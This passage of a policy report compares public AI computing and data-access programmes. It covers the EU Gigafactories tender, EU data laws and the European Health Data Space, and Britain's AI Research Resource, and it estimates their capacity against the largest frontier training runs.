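After expansion, a large site of the minimum size could carry out a run about a third the size of the largest in 2026. But if EuroHPC JU signs contracts in spring 2027 and the builders take their full 18 months, the first sites will open in autumn 2028 with at most 40,000 chips.

By then, two more years of fivefold annual growth would have taken the largest runs from 10^27 to 2.5×10^28 FLOP, about 180 times what a new large site could do in 100 days. The expansion can take another 12 months after money from the new EU budget becomes available. If it finished in autumn 2029, the site would be 2.5 times as powerful, but the largest runs would have grown fivefold again, to about 360 times what the expanded site could do in 100 days.

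Frontier growth may slow, as the first section explained. If it slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the largest run would be about 45 times too big for the site in both 2028 and 2029, because the site's expansion would only match the frontier's growth.

Consortia can build more than the minimum, although they get no extra EU money for it. AION, a French group led by the cloud company Scaleway, eventually aims to reach 288,000 H100-equivalents, which would be enough for one of the largest training runs of 2026.

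The tender's formula for counting chips could overstate how fast the sites can train models. It gives 22.5% of the weight to 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't support. Based on Nvidia's published specifications, a Blackwell B200 chip counts as about 3.3 H100s, but it is only about 2.5 times as fast for 16-bit training. A site using only B200s could therefore meet the 100,000 minimum with about three-quarters of the training speed in the table.

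One team is also unlikely to get a whole site, since public users will share the machine with the operator's commercial customers. For very heavy jobs, such as training a large general model, the operator has to give public users a single undivided block of chips only on a "best-efforts" basis.

All seven sites at full minimum size would have 600,000 H100-equivalents in total. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in the first section's table, was using about that many in December 2025. The programme could make it much easier for European companies to train and run models below the frontier, but it is too small and too late to increase the computing power used in the world's largest runs.

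### Who gets the public hours

The Union's share of computing time is open to users in member states and some associated countries. It is free for public bodies, and for small and medium-sized companies, start-ups and fast-growing firms doing their own innovation work. Larger companies can also use it free for research funded by certain EU programmes. EuroHPC JU must monitor how the time is divided among types of user and correct any serious mismatch with demand.

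Each state decides how to use the hours it has paid for. Under the draft terms, the public buyers could also resell hours, which would reduce their losses if they bought too many.

The public is buying software and services as well as access to chips. In the first contract for a large site, 60% of the time is for a managed platform where developers can build and run models. The other 40% is for ready-made services, such as a hosted model that a ministry can use for translation. Medium sites split the time equally between the two. EuroHPC JU expects small firms and public offices to prefer the ready-made services because few of them have AI engineers.

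The regulation also lets the Union give free computing time to European projects that develop "open-frontier" models. The projects would be chosen through an open competition, and the winners would have to make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. This is the programme's most direct route to a European frontier model, but a winner would need most of a site for months. At €2 per GPU-hour, the Union's half of the first-phase purchase would cover only 100 million GPU-hours over five years.

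### Two years of interest and delay

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the plan in February 2025, with a €20 billion fund for up to five sites. By June, the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest covering 60 sites in 16 member states, according to its *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025).

According to *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026* (Orru, 2025), officials postponed the formal call from December 2025 to early 2026 because they were still working on the legal framework. The call opened on 30 July 2026, with bids due on 12 November and awards expected in early 2027.

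EuroHPC JU first moved the bidding deadline to 3 December. On 5 November, it extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that states could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for large sites later moved to 30 December. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that this extension was meant to give bidders more time to prepare, and that the Commission still plans to decide in early 2027.

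No one had submitted a bid by 22 October, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). That is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders for complex contracts have little reason to file three weeks early. Most of the available information about the planned bids comes from the companies and the press.

The Spanish consortium is the best documented. Banco Santander, the construction group ACS and the telecoms company Telefónica will together own 47% of it, and the software company Multiverse Computing will own 4%. The national government will hold almost 48% and Catalonia 1%. The project has sites in Catalonia and near Madrid.

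Spain's government has approved an investment of €719 million in the consortium and another €300 million for EuroHPC JU to spend on services. It would be both a large shareholder and a customer. Private owners have a narrow majority, but Spanish taxpayers would carry much more risk than they would from the advance purchase alone.

Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos have left the consortium that the construction company Hochtief was assembling for a German bid, according to a Handelsblatt story cited in Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*. The companies declined to comment, and it isn't clear whether Hochtief will find other partners.

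In Czechia, the network operator České Radiokomunikace wants to expand a data centre it is building near Prague. Jan Kavalírek, who works on its bid, told the news site Lupa.cz that another unexpected delay did not look very professional. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that the company has signed agreements with Multiverse and the German firm Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts of capacity. A full medium site needs about 120 megawatts for its computing equipment, so these two customers would use a useful part of one, but probably not most of it.

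### Scale, chips and customers

Large American technology companies planned to spend about 20 times the programme's €30 billion on data centres in 2026 alone, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. The €30 billion already includes the €20 billion in private investment that the Commission hopes to attract. The Commission fairly describes public money as a way to start that investment, not as the full budget.

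Spreading the money over many countries makes the scale problem worse. If all 600,000 chips were at one site, they could perform 2×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, twice as much as the largest runs of 2026. The largest site the rules require could do about a sixth of that. EuroHPC JU expects the sites to be in at least seven member states, and 18 have signed the joint purchasing agreement. A state's commitment normally supports a site on its own territory, so the funding method tends to spread the sites out.

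According to the tender, cross-border projects serve researchers and smaller companies in more places and help create a balanced European AI landscape. Several medium-sized sites may serve those users as well as one enormous site, but they are a poor choice for training a frontier model.

The sites will also depend on American chips. Stan (2026) raised this objection in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* on the day the call opened. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had already said that Europe cannot yet make such chips and would have to buy them elsewhere. The Commission has since signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia get hardware, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).

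The European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* argues that large, predictable orders will encourage European companies to design processors and eventually make them. The tender does little to secure those orders. It encourages bidders to consider European chips for the expansion but doesn't require any, and it rewards the newest and fastest hardware, which for now favours Nvidia. The software rules are firmer, since bidders are expected to have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software running within four years of opening.

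Three participants in the application process doubted that enough customers would come, because few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to Fakti.bg. They also objected to an equal split between training and using models, since they estimated demand at about 30% training and 70% use. But the split in the tender is between a managed platform and ready-made services, and customers can run finished models on either. It also applies only to the public purchase, and officials can change it in later contracts.

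The worry about training customers is more serious, because operators could fill their sites by renting space to American cloud companies, which the tender allows. These companies would run their own services and be exempt from many of the rules meant to keep the sites under European control. The Commission accepts them as a way to make a site viable early on, and asks bidders to plan for a wider range of European customers later. If those customers don't appear, the Union could help finance data centres for the companies it wants to depend on less.

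### What the Union could control

Every Gigafactory will have a public governance body, with members from the Commission and the states that fund the site. This body must approve any major change to the site's ownership or strategic purpose, and any access agreement with a foreign organisation that raises security concerns. The operator must screen users across the whole site, including any part that an American cloud company rents. The governance body will monitor the types of users and can suggest stricter checks.

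These powers mostly concern who uses the machine. They could keep out a developer with links to a hostile government, but they don't require a trusted developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to stop training if a test finds any.

The tender requires projects to comply with the AI Act, the Union's general AI law, but developers that sell models in Europe must do so anyway. As adopted in 2024, the act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A site with 25,000 H100s running at 40% of peak would perform that much computation in about 12 days, so these duties would probably apply to any large general-purpose model trained at a Gigafactory, even if the purchase contract didn't require compliance.

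The American government may have some control too. Under the draft terms, operators that buy American processors must comply with any restrictions Washington puts on their use.

The Union has more say over the hours it gives away. EuroHPC JU's governing board sets the conditions for using the Union's share of computing time, and the regulation already requires winners of the open-model competition to share their models. The board could also ask winners to allow outside safety tests before release, though the regulation doesn't require this. A developer that disliked the conditions could rent chips elsewhere.

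## The European Union: legal rights of access to data

The Gigafactories would give European developers more computing time but no data. The Union relies on legal duties and supervised channels to provide data, rather than on a market in data rights like China's. Some EU laws require organisations to share data they hold, and others set conditions for voluntary sharing. Under the health data law, for example, a hospital will have to supply records for an approved project. It can recover its costs but can't withhold the records to get a higher price.

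### Public records and tractor data

The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, covers data that public bodies hold but can't simply publish because it contains personal details, trade secrets or someone else's intellectual property. Public bodies don't have to share this data, but those that do must treat similar users alike, avoid exclusive deals in most cases and protect the data, for instance by making users work in a secure processing environment. The act also regulates data intermediaries, companies that connect those who have data with those who want it. Intermediaries must register with the authorities and may not use the data for their own products.

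The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people and firms that use connected products a right to the data those products record. A farmer whose tractor records fuel use and soil conditions can demand that data from the manufacturer, or have it sent to a software company. The software company can't demand it without the farmer's agreement, and it may not use the data to build a rival tractor. The largest platform companies, which EU law calls gatekeepers, can't receive data this way. They include Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which are among the companies with the most AI computing power.

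A developer who wanted to train a model on data from 10,000 tractors would therefore need agreements with all the tractors' users. Common European data spaces, which resemble China's trusted data spaces, should make such exchanges easier in fields such as health, farming and manufacturing.

In November 2025 the European Commission added the *Data Union Strategy*, a plan to get more of this data to AI developers. In it, the Commission argues that Europe can't build strong AI models without large volumes of high-quality data. The strategy's main new institution is the data lab, which links data holders to AI developers and to the AI Factories. According to *Policy Watch Data Union Strategy*, a briefing from Luxembourg's innovation agency, Luxinnovation, the labs will pool, clean and label datasets, replace names with codes, and advise smaller companies on the law.

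The timetable in Čechmanová (2026), in *IGLO WG Digital*, has data labs starting in late 2025 and data spaces receiving another €100 million from 2026. That is about a hundredth of the public money that might go to the Gigafactories. Preparing data is cheaper than buying chips, but €100 million is a small sum if it has to cover a dozen industries in 27 countries.

### What the Digital Omnibus has changed so far

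Also in November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Union's digital laws that would rewrite much of this system. By late 2026 it had changed very little of the law on data. The part on AI rules passed on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Member states agreed their position on the rest only on 21 October, and negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has a position too, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. National leaders had called for agreement before the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely.

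| Subject | Current law | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Data Governance Act | A separate law | Repeal it and move its main rules into the Data Act |
| Data intermediaries | Must register | End compulsory registration |
| Government access to companies' data | Allowed in cases of "exceptional need" | Limit it almost entirely to public emergencies |
| Trade secrets in data from devices | Manufacturers can refuse access in narrow cases | Let them refuse more easily if secrets could reach countries with weak protection |
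| Reuse of public data by very large companies | Similar terms for similar users | Let public bodies set stricter conditions and higher fees |

The right of access to data from connected products would stay much as it is, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The proposed text could still change, and it leaves several of the Data Act's existing uncertainties unresolved, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. The Commission also proposes changing the rules for data intermediaries, as Jaeger (2026) describes in *The European Commission's Digital Package*. The change would make it easier to start an intermediary business, but it would also remove one of the checks meant to make data holders trust these businesses.

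### One application, three countries

The Union has gone furthest with health data. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space, a common system for using patient records in treatment and for secondary uses such as research. Each country must name at least one health data access body by 26 March 2027. Most duties to supply data for secondary use begin two years later.

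Suppose a German company wants to train a model to detect early lung cancer on CT scans. It needs scans and the patients' later diagnoses from Germany, Finland and France. From March 2029 it will be able to search national catalogues for suitable datasets and file a single application, which the system forwards to all three countries. If it also wants genetic data, it will have to wait until March 2031.

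The application must name everyone who will see the records, explain the project's purpose and expected benefit, and list the software and computing resources the team needs. Training an algorithm is a permitted purpose if it forms part of health research that contributes to public health or to safe, high-quality care. The regulation bans some uses, including advertising, decisions about job offers or insurance premiums, and the design of addictive products.

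By default, the company gets anonymised data. If it shows that it can't do the work with anonymised data, it can get pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names. Only the access body or a trusted third party can match the codes back to the names. A lung cancer project would probably qualify, because someone has to connect each scan to a diagnosis made years later. The company still gets only the records and details it needs.

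Each country makes its own decision on an application. An access body may recognise a permit from another country but doesn't have to, so a single application saves paperwork but can still lead to different decisions. The legal time limits also add up.

| Step | Normal limit | Limit with extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| Hospital or other holder supplies the data | 3 months | 6 months |
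| Access body makes the data available | 2 months | 2 months, or longer if it sets a later date |
| Total | 8 months | 14 months or more |

If the model needs data from all three countries, its developers must wait for the slowest one. A hospital that misses its deadline risks a penalty for each day of delay.

The company pays fees based on the cost of assessing its application and preparing the data, including the hospitals' work. The access body must estimate the bill before it issues a permit, and the company can withdraw. Countries may offer discounts to universities, public bodies and very small firms, but these probably wouldn't help this company.

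Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. But an opt-out affects only permits that an access body issues afterwards. A permit can last ten years, so someone who opts out the day after the lung cancer company gets its permit could remain in the training data for that long. Countries may let public health bodies use the records of people who have opted out, under strict conditions. The company couldn't use that exception unless it was doing the work for a public authority.

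### Getting the model out

The company's staff will work on the records through a secure processing environment, which logs what they do. They can bring in their own datasets, but they can download only non-personal data, and the access body reviews each download. A table of average survival rates is fairly easy to check, but the trained model is much harder to check because a neural network can memorise parts of its training data.

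One danger is a membership inference attack, in which someone tests a model to find out whether it was trained on a particular person's record. If everyone in the dataset had lung cancer, confirming that a person's record was included would reveal their diagnosis. Brinkmann, Augello and colleagues (2026) recommend in *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on data minimisation, pseudonymisation, anonymisation* that access bodies assess this risk before they release a model. The best test is to simulate the attack, but that takes expertise and a lot of computing power, and Brinkmann and colleagues doubt it will be feasible in most cases.

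Large models are especially difficult to assess. If nobody can check one properly, the guideline would have the developer train it on anonymised data or use a method such as differential privacy. In the usual version of that method, the software limits how far any one record can change the model at each training step, then adds random noise to the change. The protection has a precise definition. For any two datasets that differ by one person's record, and for any set of possible results S,

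P(result in S with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without it) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 1, then apart from that allowance, including a patient's record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000, which promises very little. Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget, so developers have to add up the loss over the whole run.

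More noise gives patients more protection but usually makes the model less accurate, which matters if it's supposed to find small tumours. Inside the secure environment, the company can compare the protected model with one trained without noise to measure the drop in accuracy.

The guideline isn't binding, and Brinkmann and colleagues don't set thresholds for release because so much depends on the case. So Finland could approve a model for export that France would refuse. The Commission has until March 2027 to set binding requirements for the secure environments, but those may not settle how much privacy risk is acceptable in a model.

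### Training without moving the records

So far the example has assumed that the three countries put their records in one place. The Commission can provide a shared secure environment if at least two national contact points ask for one. Otherwise the company may have to use federated learning, in which the records stay in their own countries. Each country's environment trains a copy of the model on local records and sends the changed parameters to a central server. The server averages them and sends back an updated model, and the process repeats.

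The traffic is manageable for a model of this kind. If it has 100 million parameters at four bytes each, a site sends 400 megabytes per round, or 80 gigabytes over 200 rounds. Moving 20,000 CT scans of 250 megabytes each would mean transferring 5 terabytes. Training the frontier model in the section on China's network would require sending about 6,000 times as much per exchange.

Federated training can perform about as well as a simulation with all the data in one place, but it is expensive to run and the rules for it are unsettled. Each site needs compatible records and software, and enough computing power for its share of the training. According to the *White Paper on Advancing Trusted Research Environments for Healthcare AI*, Finland has a centralised model of secure processing while Sweden favours a federated one. The company could therefore meet both in a single project. *D7.4 Technical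 specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) proposes requirements for linking secure environments but describes federated computing as an active research area.

Keeping records with the institutions that hold them doesn't by itself make them safe. In *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, Casella (2025) points out that attackers can infer private information from a federated system, or poison the model by tampering with the data or updates. He proposes running the training in protected areas of a processor, which keep data hidden even while the chip is using them.

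Synthetic data avoid some of these problems by replacing real patient records with artificial ones that have similar statistical patterns. A generator learns those patterns from the real records. The lung cancer company could use synthetic records to write and test its software while it waited for a permit. Synthetic records aren't automatically anonymous, because a generator can produce a near copy of a real patient's record, especially if the patient has a rare condition. Removing the near copies protects the patient but leaves fewer rare cases to learn from.

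| Method | What it protects | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure processing environment | Original records, which users can't take away | Dependence on the operator's tools, chips and export checks | A trained model carries personal details out |
| Federated learning | Records at each site | Compatible data, software and staff at every site | Updates leak information, or one site corrupts the model |
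| Differential privacy | Each person's contribution to the model | Lower accuracy | A high ε gives little protection |
| Synthetic data | Real records, because users see artificial ones | Loss of rare cases and subtle patterns | Some artificial patients closely resemble real ones |

Developers can combine these methods, for example by training across several secure environments with differential privacy.

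### Finland's five-year head start

Finland already runs a similar system. Its permit authority, Findata, decides on requests to combine health and social records from several public bodies or to use records from private providers. In 2024 it received 316 applications and made 340 decisions, with a median time of 82 days, according to *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025). The publisher, Quantify Research, is a consultancy that received five of the permits, but the figures come from Findata's annual review.

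The median of 82 days is just inside Findata's three-month limit for decisions. According to the official site Suomi.fi, that limit runs only from the date when the authority has all the information it needs. Applicants must also still get access to the data after the decision. Of the 340 decisions, 183 were amendments to existing permits and only 114 were new permits. If the median covers all 340 and amendments are quicker, a typical new project waits longer than 82 days.

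The large number of amendments suggests that research plans often change. A team that needs another variable or another colleague partway through a project has to go back to the authority for an amendment, and the same will be true under the European permits.

Other Finnish queues are shorter but add to the wait. Statistics Finland's *Application processing queue* lists a delay of about two months before staff start work on a request for tailored data, and four weeks for simpler requests.

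Finnish users complained that the law was unclear and difficult to apply. Parliament has since voted for a reform covering applications, anonymisation, costs and international cooperation, according to the law firm Dittmar & Indrenius' *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*. A report backed by the public innovation fund Sitra finds that health data and expertise are still fragmented, so even after years of practice, a permit authority hasn't been enough to make Finnish records ready for AI. Sitra's *Proposal* calls for a national body to collect and standardise the data and provide a secure route to high-performance computing.

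Most other EU countries have to build their systems in less time than Finland had, and for larger populations. If the whole Union used health records at Finland's rate per person, access bodies would issue about 9,000 new permits a year. The Dutch programme HDAB-NL planned to deliver only a first working version of its system in August 2026.

### Why frontier developers have little to gain

European health records are very unlikely to speed up frontier training. If each of the Union's 450 million residents had 20,000 tokens of medical notes, the total would be 9 trillion tokens, about 6% of the text in the frontier run estimated in the first section. Access bodies also could not release all of it for a general chatbot, because a permit covers only the data that a particular health project needs.

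The export rules are another obstacle. A frontier developer would have to put its most valuable model into an environment that someone else controls, then show that a model with trillions of parameters had not memorised any patient's data. Fine-tuning a smaller model for one medical task would be more practical, and the Union's access rights could help a lot with that.

The Digital Omnibus could matter more to frontier developers through its changes to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main privacy law. Under the member states' text, the law would presume that companies training or using AI have a legitimate interest in processing personal data, so they wouldn't need consent. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relays an account by the privacy group noyb, reports that this would cover old chats and social media posts, including those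 of people who were never the company's customers. People could object in specific cases, but they already have that right.

The privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Developers have already trained on much of this material, so the immediate effect would be to reduce their legal risk. The change could also provide new training data by opening up private archives of messages and documents that companies have so far been reluctant to use.

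Under another amendment, the same pseudonymised (coded) record could count as personal data for the hospital that holds the key but not for an independent company with no realistic way to identify the patient, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The health regulation lets users download only non-personal data, so lawmakers may need to make clear that coded patient records still can't leave the secure environment.

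### Holding a developer to its purpose

The permit system gives authorities unusually detailed knowledge of a training project. Before the lung cancer company sees a record, the access bodies will know who is on the team, what they plan to build and what computing they need. The public will know some of this too, because access bodies must publish applications soon after they arrive, and permits and refusals within 30 working days.

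If the company breaks the terms, an access body can revoke its permit, stop its work on the data and exclude it from the system for up to five years. Using the data for a banned purpose, taking personal data out of the secure environment or trying to identify patients can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €400 million.

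These powers are strongest while the records are in the secure environment. Suppose the company exports its model and later sells it to an insurer that wants to screen customers. The regulation bans using the patients' data to set insurance premiums, but the insurer would be applying an anonymous model to different people. An access body could try to prevent this by limiting the model's use in the permit, which may contain "any specific conditions". But the enforcement provisions cover access to data and don't mention recalling a model. After export, regulators would have to rely mainly on other laws, such as those on medical devices, insurance and AI.

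## Britain: allocating public supercomputers by application

In Britain, researchers and small companies apply for free hours on public supercomputers, and reviewers and officials choose among the applicants based on what the work is for. The European health data law similarly requires a company to explain its project before it sees any records.

The supercomputers form the AI Research Resource. The government announced the investment at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to Cambridge Open Zettascale Lab's *AI for Research*, and opened the service in July 2025. The two original machines are Dawn, at Cambridge, and the larger Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, which cost £225 million, according to University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

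The University of Bristol housed Isambard-AI in prefabricated modules that look like four large shipping containers. According to the university's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, this helped get the machine running less than two years after the government confirmed the funding. Machines of this size usually take three to five years.

### Capacity in 2026

In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), reported that Isambard-AI had 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn had 1,024 Intel chips in April 2026, the same numbers as at launch. Each Nvidia chip contains a GPU of the same generation as the H100, so Isambard-AI is equivalent to about 5,400 H100s. A team using the whole machine for 100 days at 40% of peak speed could perform 1.9×10^25 FLOP, which is roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 and about a fiftieth of the amount used in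 the largest training runs of 2026.

Cambridge has since added Zenith, a machine with AMD chips. The government spent £36 million on it to increase Cambridge's capacity sixfold, according to *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*. A sixfold increase would give Cambridge about as much computing power as Isambard-AI for a sixth of the price. Chips have become cheaper for their speed since 2023, but some of the gain may also come from measuring the new chips' speed at lower precision. Even if the sixfold figure is taken at face value, the whole resource has no more than about 11,000 H100-equivalents, well under 1% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

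### Two billion pounds and a factor of twenty

In 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose work has since moved to a larger business department, published its expansion plan, the *UK Compute Roadmap*. The roadmap promised up to £2 billion by 2030, including over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold and up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027. The Edinburgh machine will mainly replace an older one that scientists use for simulations, though it will also run AI.

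The department aims to expand Britain's public AI compute from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" to 420 in five years. Isambard-AI's rating of 21 works out at nearly four petaFLOPS per chip, or four times an H100's 16-bit speed, so this is a low-precision rating like DOE's 4 zettaFLOPS. On the same measure, 420 AI exaFLOPS equals about 109,000 H100s, slightly more than the minimum for one large, fully expanded Gigafactory. The target requires growth of about 1.8-fold a year, while the compute in frontier training runs has been growing fivefold a year.

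Most of the increase should come from a new £750 million machine, which is separate from Edinburgh's but costs the same. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), which invites organisations to host the machine, schedules a first phase for early 2028 and the full service for the financial year 2029–30. The machine would draw 20 to 30 megawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 30 megawatts could run 20,000 H100s, so the new chips would need to do about five times as much work per watt as H100s to supply most of the missing 100,000. Newer chips might achieve that, especially if officials rate them at 4-bit precision. A planned cloud service could fill some of the gap.

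The new machine is poorly suited to large training runs. £400 million of the £750 million is for chips designed to run finished models. That includes £150 million the government has promised in advance for novel designs, partly to help British chip companies, according to *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The other £350 million has to cover conventional AI hardware and the data centre.

Most British compute will be private, according to the roadmap. DSIT expected the country to need at least 6 gigawatts of data centres suited to AI by 2030, and the new public machine would use about 0.5% of that. To attract private builders, the government has designated five AI Growth Zones, where it helps large data centres get land and power, according to its progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*.

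### How a team gets computing time

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, runs most of the application routes. Small grants are available at any time, while the largest open call has fixed deadlines, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The table's limit for small companies comes from the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026).

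| Route | Open to | GPU-hours per project | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and teams testing code | Up to 10,000 in three months | Rolling assessment |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 in three months | UKRI and department staff check that the project is in scope and would benefit |
| AI Open Access | Universities, companies and public bodies | 50,000 to 1.4 million in 6 or 12 months | Review by other applicants, with a partial lottery |
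| Sovereign AI | Start-ups doing AI research in Britain | Up to 1 million | The Sovereign AI fund |
| AI Security Institute | The institute's own work | No published figure in the roadmap | The institute |

Suppose a university team wants 1.4 million GPU-hours to train a model that predicts the properties of new materials. Materials research is one of the six priorities in *AI open access call* (2026), along with fusion energy, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. The team must show that it has used GPUs before and can't progress without more of them.

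Once UKRI has checked that the project is eligible, the team has to review up to five proposals from other applicants. UKRI separates the reviewers into pools so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking down a rival, and it rejects any team that doesn't finish its reviews on time. Proposals fall into three tiers by score. Those in the top tier get computing time first, by lottery if there isn't enough for all of them. Those in the middle tier can then enter a lottery for what is left. Staff at UKRI and the department make the final decision.

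If the team wins, it gets the equivalent of 160 chips running all year, enough for 2×10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak performance. That could produce a strong scientific model, but it is about one five-hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs. The call offered only 8 million GPU-hours in total, enough for five grants of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum.

Winning applicants receive free computing time rather than money, and companies must pay for part of the project themselves. The free computing can make up at most 70% of the project's cost for a small firm doing research, and 35% for a medium-sized firm developing a product. This requirement should discourage companies from asking for time on projects they don't value, although it doesn't apply to universities.

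### Sixty-seven million hours

Start-ups have their own route to public compute through Sovereign AI, a government venture fund with up to £500 million. The fund considers whether a company matters to British capability, how good its technology is, whether it can grow and how much compute it needs, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*.

DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* (2026) describes the fund's first grants of free supercomputer time, which went to six companies in April 2026. They include Prima Mente, which studies brain diseases, and Cosine, which makes coding agents for defence and other regulated industries. In return, some recipients gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investment. Taxpayers may therefore share in the gains if those companies do well, which the other routes don't offer.

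Within three months of opening the scheme, the fund had received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The most that Isambard-AI could supply in a year is

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours = 47.7 million GPU-hours

The start-ups had therefore asked for 1.4 times as much computing as the machine could supply in a year, even if it never stopped for maintenance and served no universities, other companies or government users.

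The fund doubled the start-ups' allocation in June. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* put the original offer at about £20 million a year. At £2 to £2.60 per GPU-hour, roughly the market price used earlier, the doubled offer would be 15 to 20 million GPU-hours a year. Applicants had asked for more than three times that amount in a single quarter. The first round had closed by late November.

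The companies probably requested more computing time than they would have used if they had to pay. At the same prices, 67 million GPU-hours would cost £134 million to £174 million, and many young companies would have made do with less. When the time is free, it is hard to tell a company that badly needs 500,000 hours from one that would merely like them. India subsidises rented chips instead, so users still pay part of the price.

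Forecasts of national demand are even less reliable. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports a study by the consultancy Technopolis, which estimates that British users need 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. Meeting the current estimate would take about 4 million H100s running constantly, over twice as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15% of demand, but 15% of 33 billion hours is about 100 times what Isambard-AI can supply. The two estimates can't both be right if they measure the same thing. The public machines are clearly oversubscribed, but these estimates can't be used to decide how large they should be.

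### Choosing by merit

A university team with a good idea can get supercomputer time by application that it could not afford to buy, whereas a private cloud company would sell the same hours to whoever paid most. Applicants know the criteria in advance and can read in the published rules how reviewers rank proposals.

The usual complaint about such systems is delay. DSIT admitted in the roadmap that Britain's earlier allocation had been too slow and had prioritised keeping machines busy over what users achieved. The Open Access call was quicker, with applications closing on 17 July 2026 and the earliest projects able to start on 24 August. That five-week wait is short for a research grant but still long for a start-up that could rent GPUs the same day, and a team that misses the deadline has to wait for another call.

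Grants have also been small. An earlier UKRI call had 2 million GPU-hours in total and a limit of 150,000 per project. The new maximum is nine times higher, in line with the roadmap's principle of "big bets over small wins". But the number of chips is fixed, so each large grant means turning away several smaller teams, and reviewers are often poor at predicting which research will succeed. The lottery is a sensible response because reviewers no longer have to pretend they can rank proposals of nearly equal quality.

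Sovereign AI relies much more on official judgement, because its staff have to identify companies that matter to the country. Some cases are hard to judge. Odyssey, one of the first six recipients, has a large British research team but also operates in California. Public compute may persuade it to keep more of its work in Britain, but it might have done so anyway.

DSIT and the fund also hope to make Britain less dependent on foreign suppliers. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* argues that a decision abroad in June 2026, which cut British firms off from an Anthropic model, was the whole case for sovereign AI. The decision does show the danger of relying on one foreign supplier, but Isambard-AI is far too small to train a replacement for a frontier model, and its chips are American. It could still let British companies keep running and adapting open models if they lost access to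 commercial ones.

### What users have done with it

The consultancy London Economics evaluated the resource's first phase for the government. According to Salmon, the firm found 414 projects from 43 universities, and about two-fifths of all users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. Capacity met demand during the period studied, but the evaluators already saw signs of strain as start-ups joined.

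The results are encouraging for a service this young, but they depend on users' own accounts. Users who received free compute have little reason to call it useless, and may have been able to do the work elsewhere. A companion study estimates a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending, but it covers the government's AI compute investments more broadly and doesn't show the return on these two machines.

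Astronomical AI, a small British company, used Isambard-AI to train models on CT scans for lung cancer diagnosis and radiotherapy planning. Other teams have trained language models that cover Welsh, Gaelic and Cornish, and checked whether skin cancer apps work equally well on different skin tones. Scientists have used Dawn to work on personalised cancer vaccines, according to Computer Weekly's *Dawn supercomputer gets sixfold boost thanks to £36m funding injection*. None of these projects needs a frontier-sized machine, and most would attract little commercial investment.

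### Finding data for the machines

Projects like the one on CT scans also need public-sector records. The government has two main programmes to provide access to them. The National Data Library is meant to make data from across the public sector easier to find, combine and use. The Health Data Research Service is meant to let researchers apply for national health records in one place instead of negotiating with several bodies. In April 2025 the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, promised the Health Data Research Service up to £600 million.

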